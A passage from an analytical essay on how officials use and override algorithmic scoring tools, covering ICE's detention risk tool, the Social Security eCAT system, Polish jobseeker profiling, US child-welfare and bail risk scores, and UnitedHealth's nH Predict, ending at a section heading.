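The officer agrees or disagrees with the output, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Supervisors who override a recommendation must type a justification, which makes the recommendation a soft stop, but they don't have to look at the factors behind the scores. If the output is "supervisor to determine", they can detain or release the person without giving a reason. Many detainees can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but the review isn't automatic and many have no lawyer, so the first decision often stands.

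### Supervisors changed the tool first

Soon after its national launch in January 2013, the tool recommended release for 0.8% of people, bond for 33% and detention without bond for 47%, and left 20% to supervisors. Across all cases, supervisors released 10%, set a bond for 15% and detained 76% without bond. They overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, most often to refuse a bond. Some field offices, for example, never offered bond to anyone with a drink-driving arrest.

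ICE responded in January 2014 by changing the scores. Headquarters told field offices that the changes would bring the tool closer to "actual Detain/Release decisions" and reduce the number of overrides. In 2013, a single recent conviction for drug possession added 2 points, and a total of up to 4 counted as a low risk to public safety. From January 2014, the same conviction added 4 points, and the limit for low risk was 3. A person with only that conviction was now a medium risk, and the tool would typically leave the decision to the supervisor. A supervisor who detained such a person in 2013 might have had to override a release recommendation and explain why, but after the change the same decision needed no explanation and didn't count as an override.

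The override rate could therefore fall without any supervisor deciding a case differently. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the change on supervisors' practice, not on evidence that people rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. The revision also gave more credit for family ties and a settled home, so it wasn't harsher for everyone.

ICE had introduced the tool to make detention depend on risk instead of local custom. Adjusting the scores to match local custom worked against that purpose, because the tool then presented supervisors' existing habits as assessments of risk. Fitting the tool to its users still had some merit, since repeated overrides in one direction can be a sign that a rule is wrong, and ICE acknowledged from the start that the software ignored relevant facts, such as conditions in a person's home country.

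In February 2015 ICE revised the tool again to match the Obama administration's deportation priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to the flight-risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high-risk rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond. The table shows the usual recommendation for people without a special vulnerability or a mandatory-detention charge.

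| Public-safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

*The Human Factor* (2021), a statistical study of the tool, found that how often officers disagreed with it varied with the political context, and that their disagreement contributed to more punitive versions. The officers and the software influenced each other, which makes what happened next harder to study.

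### The removal of "release"

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, later said ICE made the change to match an executive order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). The order, which President Trump signed in early 2017, called for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

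Despite that headline, the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor. But when ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, it also cut these referrals by two-thirds, and the tool began recommending detention in more than 90% of cases. Officers and supervisors still had the authority to override the tool and release people.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) estimated the effect using regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before and just after a date, allowing for the trend on either side. If the release rate had been falling by 0.1 percentage points a week, the trend alone would take it from 10% to 9.9% the following week. A sudden drop to 5% would need another explanation, and the software change would be an obvious candidate if nothing else changed that day.

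Hausman found that the share of people whom ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more than before, even though the tool now recommended detention much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no comparable pattern among judges in criminal bail cases, and suggests that ICE officers may defer more because they answer to their supervisors. Because officers had already been rejecting most release recommendations, losing those recommendations may account for only part of the drop. The cut in referrals could account for some of the rest, since cases that used to reach a supervisor with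 no recommendation now arrived marked "detain". ICE made both changes together, so comparing dates can't show how much each contributed. Hausman also couldn't separate the effect of changed flight-risk scores from that of changed recommendations, and had no data on race or nationality.

### Following the software or following the policy

Officers may have detained more people because they knew the new administration wanted it, not because of what the software showed them. The method partly addresses this objection, since an order that officers gradually absorbed from early in the year should have produced a steady decline rather than a sudden drop in June. But if managers told staff about the new policy when they changed the software, the effects of the announcement and the software would look the same. Officers might also have read the software change itself as an instruction, in which case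 a memo might have worked just as well.

Records from ICE's New York office support this objection more strongly than the national estimate does. Hausman (2020) analysed them for a lawsuit in *Declaration of David Hausman*, and gave separate figures for people whom the tool rated as a low risk for both flight and public safety. ICE detained 53% of these people without bond up to 5 June 2017 and more than 96% afterwards. Hausman told the court that the change in the tool's recommendations had caused the change in decisions.

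However, the 53% is an average over more than four years in which the rate varied a great deal. Subtracting the annual figures from Hausman's totals splits 2017 into two parts:

| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 66 (58%) |
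| 2017, to 5 June | 155 | 148 | 123 (79%) |
| 2017, from 6 June | 89 | 0 | 85 (96%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 158 (97%) |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 67 (96%) |

The detention rate rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and early 2017, while the tool was still recommending release for nearly everyone in this group. In those five months, ICE detained at least 116 of the 148 people whom the tool had recommended for release. The detention rate rose by another 17 points after the software changed. This fits the sequence found in *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), in which officers began to dissent from the tool in February 2017 and ICE then changed the tool to match their decisions. That working paper used records from the same civil-liberties group that supplied Hausman's.

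In 2018, the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people and referred the other 144 to a supervisor without a recommendation. ICE detained at least 139 of those 144. Automation bias can't explain these detentions, because supervisors had no recommendation to follow, but a policy that they knew about could. The software still made the policy easier to carry out, because supervisors no longer had to justify detaining someone whom the tool would have released.

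New York was one office, and low-risk people were about 5% of its cases in 2018, so these records don't refute the national study. Most plausibly, the new policy had already changed many decisions by June 2017, and the software then extended it to officers who hadn't yet changed theirs. Separating the effects of the policy and the software would require some offices that got only the new software and others that got only the new policy, but ICE changed the tool for everyone at once.

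The law didn't require most of the New York detentions. In 2018 the office detained 3,242 people without bond, and Hausman counted 1,854 refusals of release in cases where detention wasn't mandatory.

### Lawsuits and present use

Outsiders know these details mainly because they sued. When Evans and Koulish asked for the tool's scoring rules, Homeland Security said it had no such records. It later agreed to hand over documents in a settlement signed the day before President Trump took office in January 2017. In July 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE about the 2017 change, and that December it sued to get an answer.

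NYCLU then used the records in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit on behalf of New York detainees for which Hausman wrote the declaration. In May 2020 the judge ordered the New York office to stop applying a no-release policy and to assess people individually.

Federal law requires ICE to consider the least restrictive setting for young migrants who turn 18 in government custody. After a July 2020 court order, ICE drafted a message, *Use of Risk Classification Assessment Tool in Age Out Determinations*, that instructed officers not to run the tool in these cases because it never recommends release. The instruction limited which decisions officers could use the tool for but did not change its recommendations.

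ICE was still using the tool when Homeland Security's Inspector General examined it in 2024. Officers had skipped the assessment for a third of the people they detained, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. No office was overseeing the tool when ICE removed the release recommendation, because the responsible office had disbanded five months earlier, in January 2017, and ICE hadn't replaced it.

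Over two fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended for detention, or about 3%. HSToday reports that the Inspector General sampled 266 of these releases and found that staff hadn't sufficiently justified 190 of them. The criticism is fair because the tool requires a justification. But the sample included only releases, so it couldn't show how many of the other 327,724 people ICE could safely have released. Officers who know that auditors check only releases also have another reason to detain.

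### Disability claims and the official explanation

The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, affects the reasons for a decision more directly than its outcome. The agency pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. State examiners usually make the first decision on a claim, following five steps set by regulation. The agency began introducing eCAT nationally in 2009 to take examiners through these steps on screen and produce the Disability Determination Explanation, the official account of why they allowed or denied the claim.

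Required fields make examiners' files more complete. *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) reviewed 500 claims that examiners had decided without a doctor's signature. It checked whether each file addressed four issues, such as the credibility of the claimant's account of symptoms, and found no gaps in the 366 claims processed with the tool (eCAT) and 11 in the 134 processed without it. It didn't check whether examiners had handled the issues correctly. Staff interviewed for an earlier audit praised eCAT for training new examiners, but cautioned that "bad examiners are still bad examiners even if they use eCAT".

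Examiners allowed 39.1% of claims with eCAT and 50.0% without it. Claims in the two groups had similar characteristics, but examiners could choose whether to use the tool, so eCAT may not have caused the difference. The auditors noted that the eCAT rate was closer to the national average of about 36%, and thought the tool might be making decisions more consistent. That would be an improvement only if the national average was closer to the correct rate, which the auditors didn't test.

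In a separate sample of appeals, mostly from Virginia and Connecticut, however, judges and other appeal staff allowed 73.4% of claims where examiners had used eCAT, compared with 65.1% where they hadn't. Examiners using the tool may have refused more valid claims, or their fuller explanations may have helped judges see what the examiners had overlooked. Of the 52 judges and attorneys who answered the auditors' questions, 28 considered the new explanations an improvement and 11 did not.

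eCAT can also keep reasons out. Talbert's main example is the blocked rule mentioned at the start, Rule 204.00. It belongs to guidelines that the agency published in 1979 to make the last of the five steps more consistent, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024). That step asks whether the claimant could do other work. If a claimant's circumstances match a rule exactly, the rule "directs" the answer. Otherwise examiners can use it as a "framework", a guide that leaves them to explain their own conclusion. Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work, and usually points to a denial.

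Talbert treats the block, introduced in version 9.0 of eCAT, as changing how the regulation works without amending it. But Talbert also says it kept examiners from using the rule "inadvertently", which suggests that the agency only wanted to prevent mistakes. The agency's manual also has a page on using Rule 204.00 as a framework, listed in the Social Security Administration's *Medical-Vocational Guidelines*. The block may therefore have enforced existing policy, and even protected some claimants from a hasty denial. Still, the agency could have used a block to enforce a wrong reading of the law just as effectively.

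Such a block would also be hard for a court to notice, because the examiner's explanation doesn't show which reasons the software made unavailable. A judge who finds no mention of an argument will probably assume the examiner didn't think it important.

eCAT may exclude fewer reasons than its menus suggest. The Social Security Administration's *Required Written Analysis for a Failure to Follow Prescribed Treatment Determination* (2024) requires examiners to write an analysis in a section for findings of fact and evidence when a claimant hasn't followed prescribed treatment. If examiners can write freely there, they can record a reason that no menu offers. Claimants who appeal far enough also get a hearing before a judge who decides the claim afresh. Courts mainly review that judge's decision, so an omission in eCAT matters most to people who accept the first refusal.

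eCAT itself seems to be on its way out. Talbert described it as mandatory in May 2026, but the Social Security Administration's *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026), a manual page revised that October, refers to children's claims "previously processed" in eCAT and to others in a newer system, the Disability Case Processing System. The newer system has required steps too. When a child's claim comes up for reconsideration, for instance, a medical or psychological consultant must complete and sign the prescribed form before making the new determination.

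### When a software setting might be a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before the rule can bind anyone. The Act exempts rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure, as well as general statements of policy. Courts look at what a measure does in practice, so an agency can't avoid this process simply by calling a binding rule "guidance".

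Talbert argues that software can bind officials in the same way, and proposes that agencies consider consulting the public when a design meets three conditions. Officials must be required to use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, and it must both limit lines of reasoning that the law permits and help produce the official record that courts review. Talbert would exempt minor changes to screens and workflow, and doesn't ask agencies to publish their source code.

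The agencies would naturally argue that these tools only organise internal work. A regulation already sets out the five steps for disability claims, and eCAT displays them on screen. ICE can add that officers use its tool for advice and then decide each case individually. Talbert replies that the agency sets the software's limits before anyone opens a case, and that an examiner can't adjust them for a particular claimant.

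Neither system clearly meets Talbert's test. eCAT helps produce the official record, but if examiners were never supposed to let Rule 204.00 direct a decision, the block removed no option that the law allowed. ICE's change probably affected far more people, and Talbert considers it the stronger example. Yet Evans and Koulish found that ICE doesn't show the tool's output to the immigration judges who review detention, so the tool appears to fail the condition about the official record. Oddly, this means an agency could avoid meeting the test by keeping its software's output secret.

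*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes a broader test for guidance that binds an agency's own staff. The factors are whether the agency could have acted without the guidance, how strongly the guidance indirectly binds the people the agency regulates, whether staff can contest it internally, and who its audience is. Some of these factors would favor ICE. The law already gave it discretion to detain, it addressed the tool to its own officers, and they could override it. But the indirect effect on detainees was severe, and an officer's power to override the tool matters less when supervisors reverse more of the releases.

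The change to the tool became widely known only through press reports in June 2018, a year after ICE made it. ICE could point out that the executive order to end "catch and release" was public, but the order didn't reveal that software would stop recommending release even for people it rated as low-risk.

The dispute about why officers released fewer people affects whether the software setting counts as a binding rule. The setting looks much like one if officers were responding to the tool no longer recommending release, but if they were following a policy they already knew about, the policy was the rule and the setting is evidence of it. In *Velesaca*, the New York detainees challenged the no-release policy itself and used the tool's records to help prove that it existed, so they didn't have to persuade the judge that software can be a rule.

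## Polish jobseeker profiles and American risk scores: why override rates differ

ICE officers could overrule their software if they gave a reason. Polish job counsellors had much the same right from 2014 to 2019, and American child-protection workers and judges who see risk scores have it too. How often they override the software varies widely. In the Polish system's first months, counsellors changed fewer than one result in a hundred, whereas bail judges in Kentucky rejected about two-thirds of the recommendations to release defendants without requiring bail money.

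### How Poland profiled jobseekers

Poland's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, had too little money to help everyone who registered. In 2014 the government introduced a scoring system to decide which kinds of help each person could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person at a computer and completed a form with 24 questions. The software filled in eight of the answers from registration data, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. The counsellor answered the other 16 questions by choosing from fixed lists.

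Jobseekers never saw these lists of answers, because the labour ministry feared that people would pick whichever ones brought the most help. The questions sounded open-ended, so counsellors had to match what people told them to the nearest option. One question, about obstacles to finding work, had 22 possible answers, but none mentioned homelessness or a criminal record. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a counsellor who ticked "too much competition" for people whose real problem was having no address.

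Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that the system considered the person less employable. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, people who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, and people who thought the job centre should find them work received 7. Women received 1 point for being women. The total determined the profile:

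| Points | Profile | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| 0–22 | I | Mainly job offers, with other help in justified cases |
| 23–59 | II | The widest choice, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| 60–155 | III | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that few centres offered |

About two-thirds of jobseekers were in the second profile and about 30% in the third. The third profile's one advantage was that people kept their free health insurance without having to look for work.

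The points didn't come from any analysis of who finds a job. Using internal documents, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) found in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed these targets to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling the public. Nobody had measured how often the tool was right, so counsellors couldn't have found out.

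### Why counsellors rarely changed the result

Formally, the counsellor made the final decision. The government reaffirmed this in its explanation of a later bill, published by the Sejm, Poland's lower house of parliament. The counsellor could accept a profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change it. A green message on the screen warned that the system recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them.

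Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles in the early months. About half of the counsellors had changed at least one, so most knew they could. The rate later rose but stayed below 4%.

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that Polish counsellors were reluctant to override the profiling algorithm even though they were critical of it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. Too much trust in the computer therefore doesn't explain the counsellors' reluctance very well. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on mental limitations and neglected the influence of policy, workplace organisation, professional standards and technology.

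Lack of time was one of these influences. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes that December, and in 2015 most took no more than four, so even a short written justification could have made an interview much longer. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the digital-rights researcher Jedrzej Niklas.

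Accepting a third-profile result also reduced a counsellor's later work. Some counsellors met people in that profile only twice a year, compared with up to once a week for people in the second. One told researchers that not having to take care of third-profile people was "a big plus". A counsellor who moved someone from the third profile to the second had to write a justification and then hold more meetings.

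In its handbook, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if a jobseeker's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This presented the override as a way to catch dishonest applicants, which may have made it seem less suitable for correcting a bad formula.

Local management seems to have mattered too. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), report that 32% of offices made no changes in the first half-year. At the national rate, an office that profiled 1,000 people would make about six changes, and the chance of its making none would be well below 1%, so chance can't explain why so many offices made none unless they were tiny. All the offices had the same software and law, so the difference probably came from their managers, staffing or clients.

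### Choosing the answers instead

The override rate also missed some disagreement, because counsellors could influence the profile through the answers they entered, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues have documented in several studies. Counsellors did not have to justify changing a profile this way.

Suppose a jobseeker who registered both to find work and to get health insurance has 60 points, just enough for the third profile. The form allowed only one main reason for registering. Health insurance added 4 points and help with finding work added none, so choosing help with finding work instead would lower the total to 56 and make the person eligible for training. Either answer would be true, unlike the fictitious data in Colorado's benefits system. It is often impossible to distinguish interpreting an answer from manipulating the score.

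The points were secret at first, but a leaked questionnaire appeared in the press in 2014 and campaigners later published the scoring rules. Counsellors could also have learned from experience which answers led to which profile. Some jobseekers used the published rules to get the profile they wanted.

Steering may have been fairly common, judging by a survey. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one counsellor in each of 190 offices what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Of the counsellors, 18% said they always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did so half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% always left it alone. If "usually" means three times in four, counsellors corrected nearly 60% of the profiles they thought were wrong. Since they corrected fewer than 4% of all profiles, they would have thought at most about 7% were wrong.

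That override rate is surprisingly low for a tool that most job centres wanted to change. Counsellors may have exaggerated how often they corrected it, or they may have disliked the system in general while agreeing with most of its results. But a counsellor who chooses the answers with a particular profile in mind will seldom see a result that looks wrong. Nobody has counted how often this happened, so the true rate of disagreement is unknown.

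### How profiling ended

Jobseekers had no specific procedure for appealing a profile, and the ministry refused to publish the scoring rules. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, sued to obtain the rules and won in 2016. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, partly because it scored women differently from men.

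The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it on 6 June 2018, mainly on the formal ground that parliament had left it to a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, to specify which personal data the tool could use. The Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018) records that the Commissioner had also complained about the lack of an adequate way to challenge a profile. The Tribunal separately alerted parliament and the ministry to gaps in the law on how job centres assigned profiles.

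The government abolished profiling in 2019, even though counsellors had the formal power to disagree with a profile. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the abolition mainly to the ruling, together with the evaluation in job centres. The ruling didn't depend on how rarely counsellors had used their power to disagree.

### Colorado's child-protection teams

American child-protection agencies receive reports about more than seven million children a year. Staff decide whether to investigate each report ("screen it in") or close it ("screen it out"), and some agencies give them a score that predicts future risk. Unlike a Polish profile, a score doesn't necessarily come with a recommendation, so it isn't clear whether closing a report with a score of 12 out of 20 counts as an override.

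In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied how workers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed risk scores with each other. They transcribed 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, based on 460 pieces of data, that predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those scoring 20 had a 35% chance.

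The teams first read the family's history and the new report, then discussed what to do. Those with access to the score looked at it only after this discussion. When the score agreed with their decision, they accepted it and moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone criticised such a score.

Workers found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful. One called 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were likely to be removed. Teams could have agreed on a percentage above which they would usually investigate, but none discussed these figures. Workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but usually looked for reasons to distrust them when they conflicted with the team's decision.

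Some of those reasons were good. The model didn't use the new report, so its score couldn't reflect that a child had just been injured or that a divorce had led a parent to start drinking. Workers also knew when a family already had a social worker. Other reasons were guesses. One worker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model didn't use parents' criminal records.

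Only two decisions changed because of a high score, both towards more scrutiny. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the second, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker contacted the colleagues handling that case so they could investigate the new allegation too.

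Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but the sample was small. Within the margin of error, the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. A complete lack of relationship would be odd even if nobody had looked at the scores, because two good assessments of the same risk should often agree. Perhaps the teams and the model were assessing different things, since the teams decided whether an allegation needed investigating now and the model predicted removal over two years.

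The meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool, which it has since updated, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. But the results fit the larger randomised trial in the county, in which workers with access to the scores investigated slightly more high-risk cases and treated low-risk ones much as before.

### Allegheny County's wrong scores

The best-known American tool of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016. It also gives a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people in a report. It applies to the less serious category of reports, which Pennsylvania law allows the county to dismiss. The county made investigation the default for the highest scores, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close such a report. Screeners could choose freely whether to investigate reports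 with other scores.

In the tool's early years, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the data it used, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores, which let them check whether screeners had followed the displayed scores even when these were wrong.

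Screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did much better than the students in the flight-simulator experiment, who followed about two-thirds of wrong instructions. But screeners who never looked at the scores would show the same pattern, because their decisions would depend only on the family's real circumstances. The researchers also found that screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so screeners seem to have used the scores without following them blindly.

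The American workers could do this because they also heard from the person making the report and could look up the family's records themselves. The Polish counsellor had far less to compare with the result, which came mostly from answers the same counsellor had just entered.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which also studied child-abuse hotline screening and the fault, found that staff who had done the job before the tool arrived followed the scores less closely than newer colleagues did. But it found no evidence that experienced staff were better at compensating for the wrong scores. Experience may make people more willing to disagree with a score without improving their judgment about when to do so. The fault also contributed to a difference in how often screeners investigated Black and white children with the same score.

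The county has since rebuilt the model, so these findings concern an earlier version. In May 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described the tool as still in use, with screeners considering the score alongside other information.

### Judges and recommendations

Judges have more formal independence than either group. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without bail money the default for defendants rated by a risk tool as low or moderate risk, though a judge could depart from it by giving a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) calculated that judges would have released about 90% of defendants without bail money if they had always followed the recommendations. They released about 29% that way at the first bail decision.

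Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing, not bail, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Virginia gives judges a tool that identifies people convicted of certain non-violent crimes who could safely receive an alternative to prison or jail. Judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for one.

Alex Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendations affected decisions despite these high override rates. Kentucky's law attached a lenient recommendation to low and moderate scores but left the scoring unchanged. Albright could therefore compare decisions before and after the law for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. For these defendants, the lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%.

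A recommendation can have this much effect even if judges override it most of the time. If judges would have released 30% of a group anyway, a relative increase of 40% would bring the share to 42%, and they would still override the recommendation in 58% of cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges' reputations, because a judge whose released defendant commits a violent crime can point out that the tool recommended release.

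### What could explain the difference

Polish counsellors and Kentucky judges differ in almost every relevant way, including their independence, evidence, workload, monitoring and the effort an override takes, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Comparisons within a single system are more useful, but they cover only some of the possible causes.

The effort of writing a justification can't fully explain the difference in override rates, since ICE officers had to write one to reject either kind of recommendation and still rejected release recommendations far more often than detention ones. In Poland, some counsellors changed jobseekers' answers instead of overriding the profile, which suggests that the formal override put them off. But changing the answers saved them from writing a justification and also kept their disagreement out of the ministry's records, so it doesn't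 show whether they wanted to avoid the effort or feared monitoring.

Workload probably affects override rates, but the evidence is mixed. The Colorado teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and could talk to colleagues, while Polish counsellors often had four minutes and worked alone. But bail judges also often decide within minutes, and they still disagree with the risk scores frequently. None of these studies isolated the effect of workload, which would require an agency to give some staff fewer cases and keep everything else the same.

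Independence fits the overall pattern best, since judges overrode most and the people who overrode least answered to supervisors. It is also the hardest explanation for the studies to test, because nobody assigns independence at random. The Polish offices offer some support, since counsellors with identical formal powers behaved differently in different workplaces. In Colorado, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score", so even staff who usually ignored the scores sometimes thought about how others would see them.

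The Allegheny fault gives the strongest evidence that access to other information helps people disagree with risk scores in the right cases. It doesn't show that people with such access disagree more often, because all the screeners had that access.

American researchers have mostly compared decisions made with and without a score. Colorado did this by random assignment. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied, a technical limitation meant staff could see scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. These comparisons can isolate the effect of showing a score, but they can't show how staff would behave if overrides took less work or managers stopped monitoring them.

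### Whether more overrides meant better decisions

The best evidence that overrides improved decisions comes from Allegheny, where screeners disagreed more with wrong scores than with correct ones. Their decisions also produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than following the scores alone would have. But "correct" here means only that the score shown was the one the model should have displayed, and the model can be wrong about a child even when its data are right.

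Two randomised trials suggest that scores can help when staff keep their discretion. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. When supervisors saw a score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Reports may have fallen partly because more children were no longer living at home, which wouldn't by itself show that removing them was right.

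In the other trial, child injuries fell by 29% when workers had access to an algorithm, partly because the workers examined other information more carefully. The researchers estimated that workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have alone. This is good evidence for keeping people involved. It doesn't show that overriding the algorithm more often would be even better, since the trial varied access to the algorithm, not how often workers rejected it.

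Judges' overrides are harder to assess because judges may have aims other than preventing the reoffending that the tool predicts. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges were often lenient towards young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk. Many judges regard youth as a reason for a milder sentence, although this leniency looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, because young people reoffend more. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety from introducing the tool, and estimated that following it strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but treated the young more harshly.

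In Poland, researchers can't tell which overrides were correct. The law called for help that suited each person's needs, but the ministry never tested whether the profiles achieved this. Counsellors accepted more than 99% of results, but unlike reviewers of a system known to be 99% accurate, they had no proven record to rely on. To test the profiles, the ministry would have had to give similar jobseekers, including some whom the formula had put in the third profile, different kinds of help and see who found work.

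## Health insurance: the nH Predict care-length tool and staff targets

Polish counsellors worried about how an override would look to their managers. An employer can make that worry much stronger, without changing the software, by grading staff on how closely their cases match its output. Patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, of grading the staff who manage nursing-home stays this way. No court has yet decided whether the accusation is true.

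The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, many older patients need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Such a stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* by the health-policy organisation KFF. KFF also found that 95% of Medicare Advantage members need their insurer's approval before such a stay. The insurer can also stop paying during the stay.

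### From a projection to a coverage decision

UnitedHealth's plans have used naviHealth to manage this care since July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million patients, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. It then projects how long the patient will need to stay and when they can leave.

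The two sides agree that the tool makes these projections but disagree about what happens next. UnitedHealth Group gives its account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which includes sworn statements from two naviHealth managers.

| Step | UnitedHealth's account | Plaintiffs' account |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A nurse or therapist approves the stay or refers the request to a company doctor. Until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report with each referral. | The tool recommends refusing patients who, on its prediction, need no such care. |
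| Projection | A care coordinator uses the projected stay to plan the patient's return home. | The projection fixes the date when payment will stop. |
| Review | The tool helps the coordinator choose review dates. At each review, the coordinator extends coverage or refers the case to a doctor. | Managers don't allow coordinators to depart from the projection. |
| Decision | A doctor applies Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. | The company denies coverage without properly considering the individual patient. |

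Under Medicare's criteria, a patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only an inpatient facility can provide. If UnitedHealth's account is right, a patient who still meets that test on day 30 keeps the coverage, even if the tool projected 15 days. The company says that coordinators can approve care, but only its doctors, of whom there are about 122, can deny it.

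Even by this account, the tool has more influence than "guide" suggests. Coverage continues until someone reviews the case, so an earlier review date means coverage can end earlier. The doctors also see only the cases that coordinators refer to them. If managers pushed coordinators to refer more patients, denials could rise even if every doctor applied Medicare's criteria conscientiously.

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He couldn't do physical therapy for about the first month. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth covered his nursing-facility care from 1 July and ended coverage on 20 July, although his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and limited movement. He lost his appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The plaintiffs say the company didn't review the therapist's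 notes, although by its own description of the process it had to.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) lists similar stays for the other plaintiffs, whose coverage ended after about 8 to 19 days. The lawyers see this as a sign that one system produced all the denials. But according to the complaint, naviHealth refused to give patients their nH Predict reports because the reports were proprietary, so the plaintiffs couldn't check whether coverage had ended on the projected dates.

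### The 1% target

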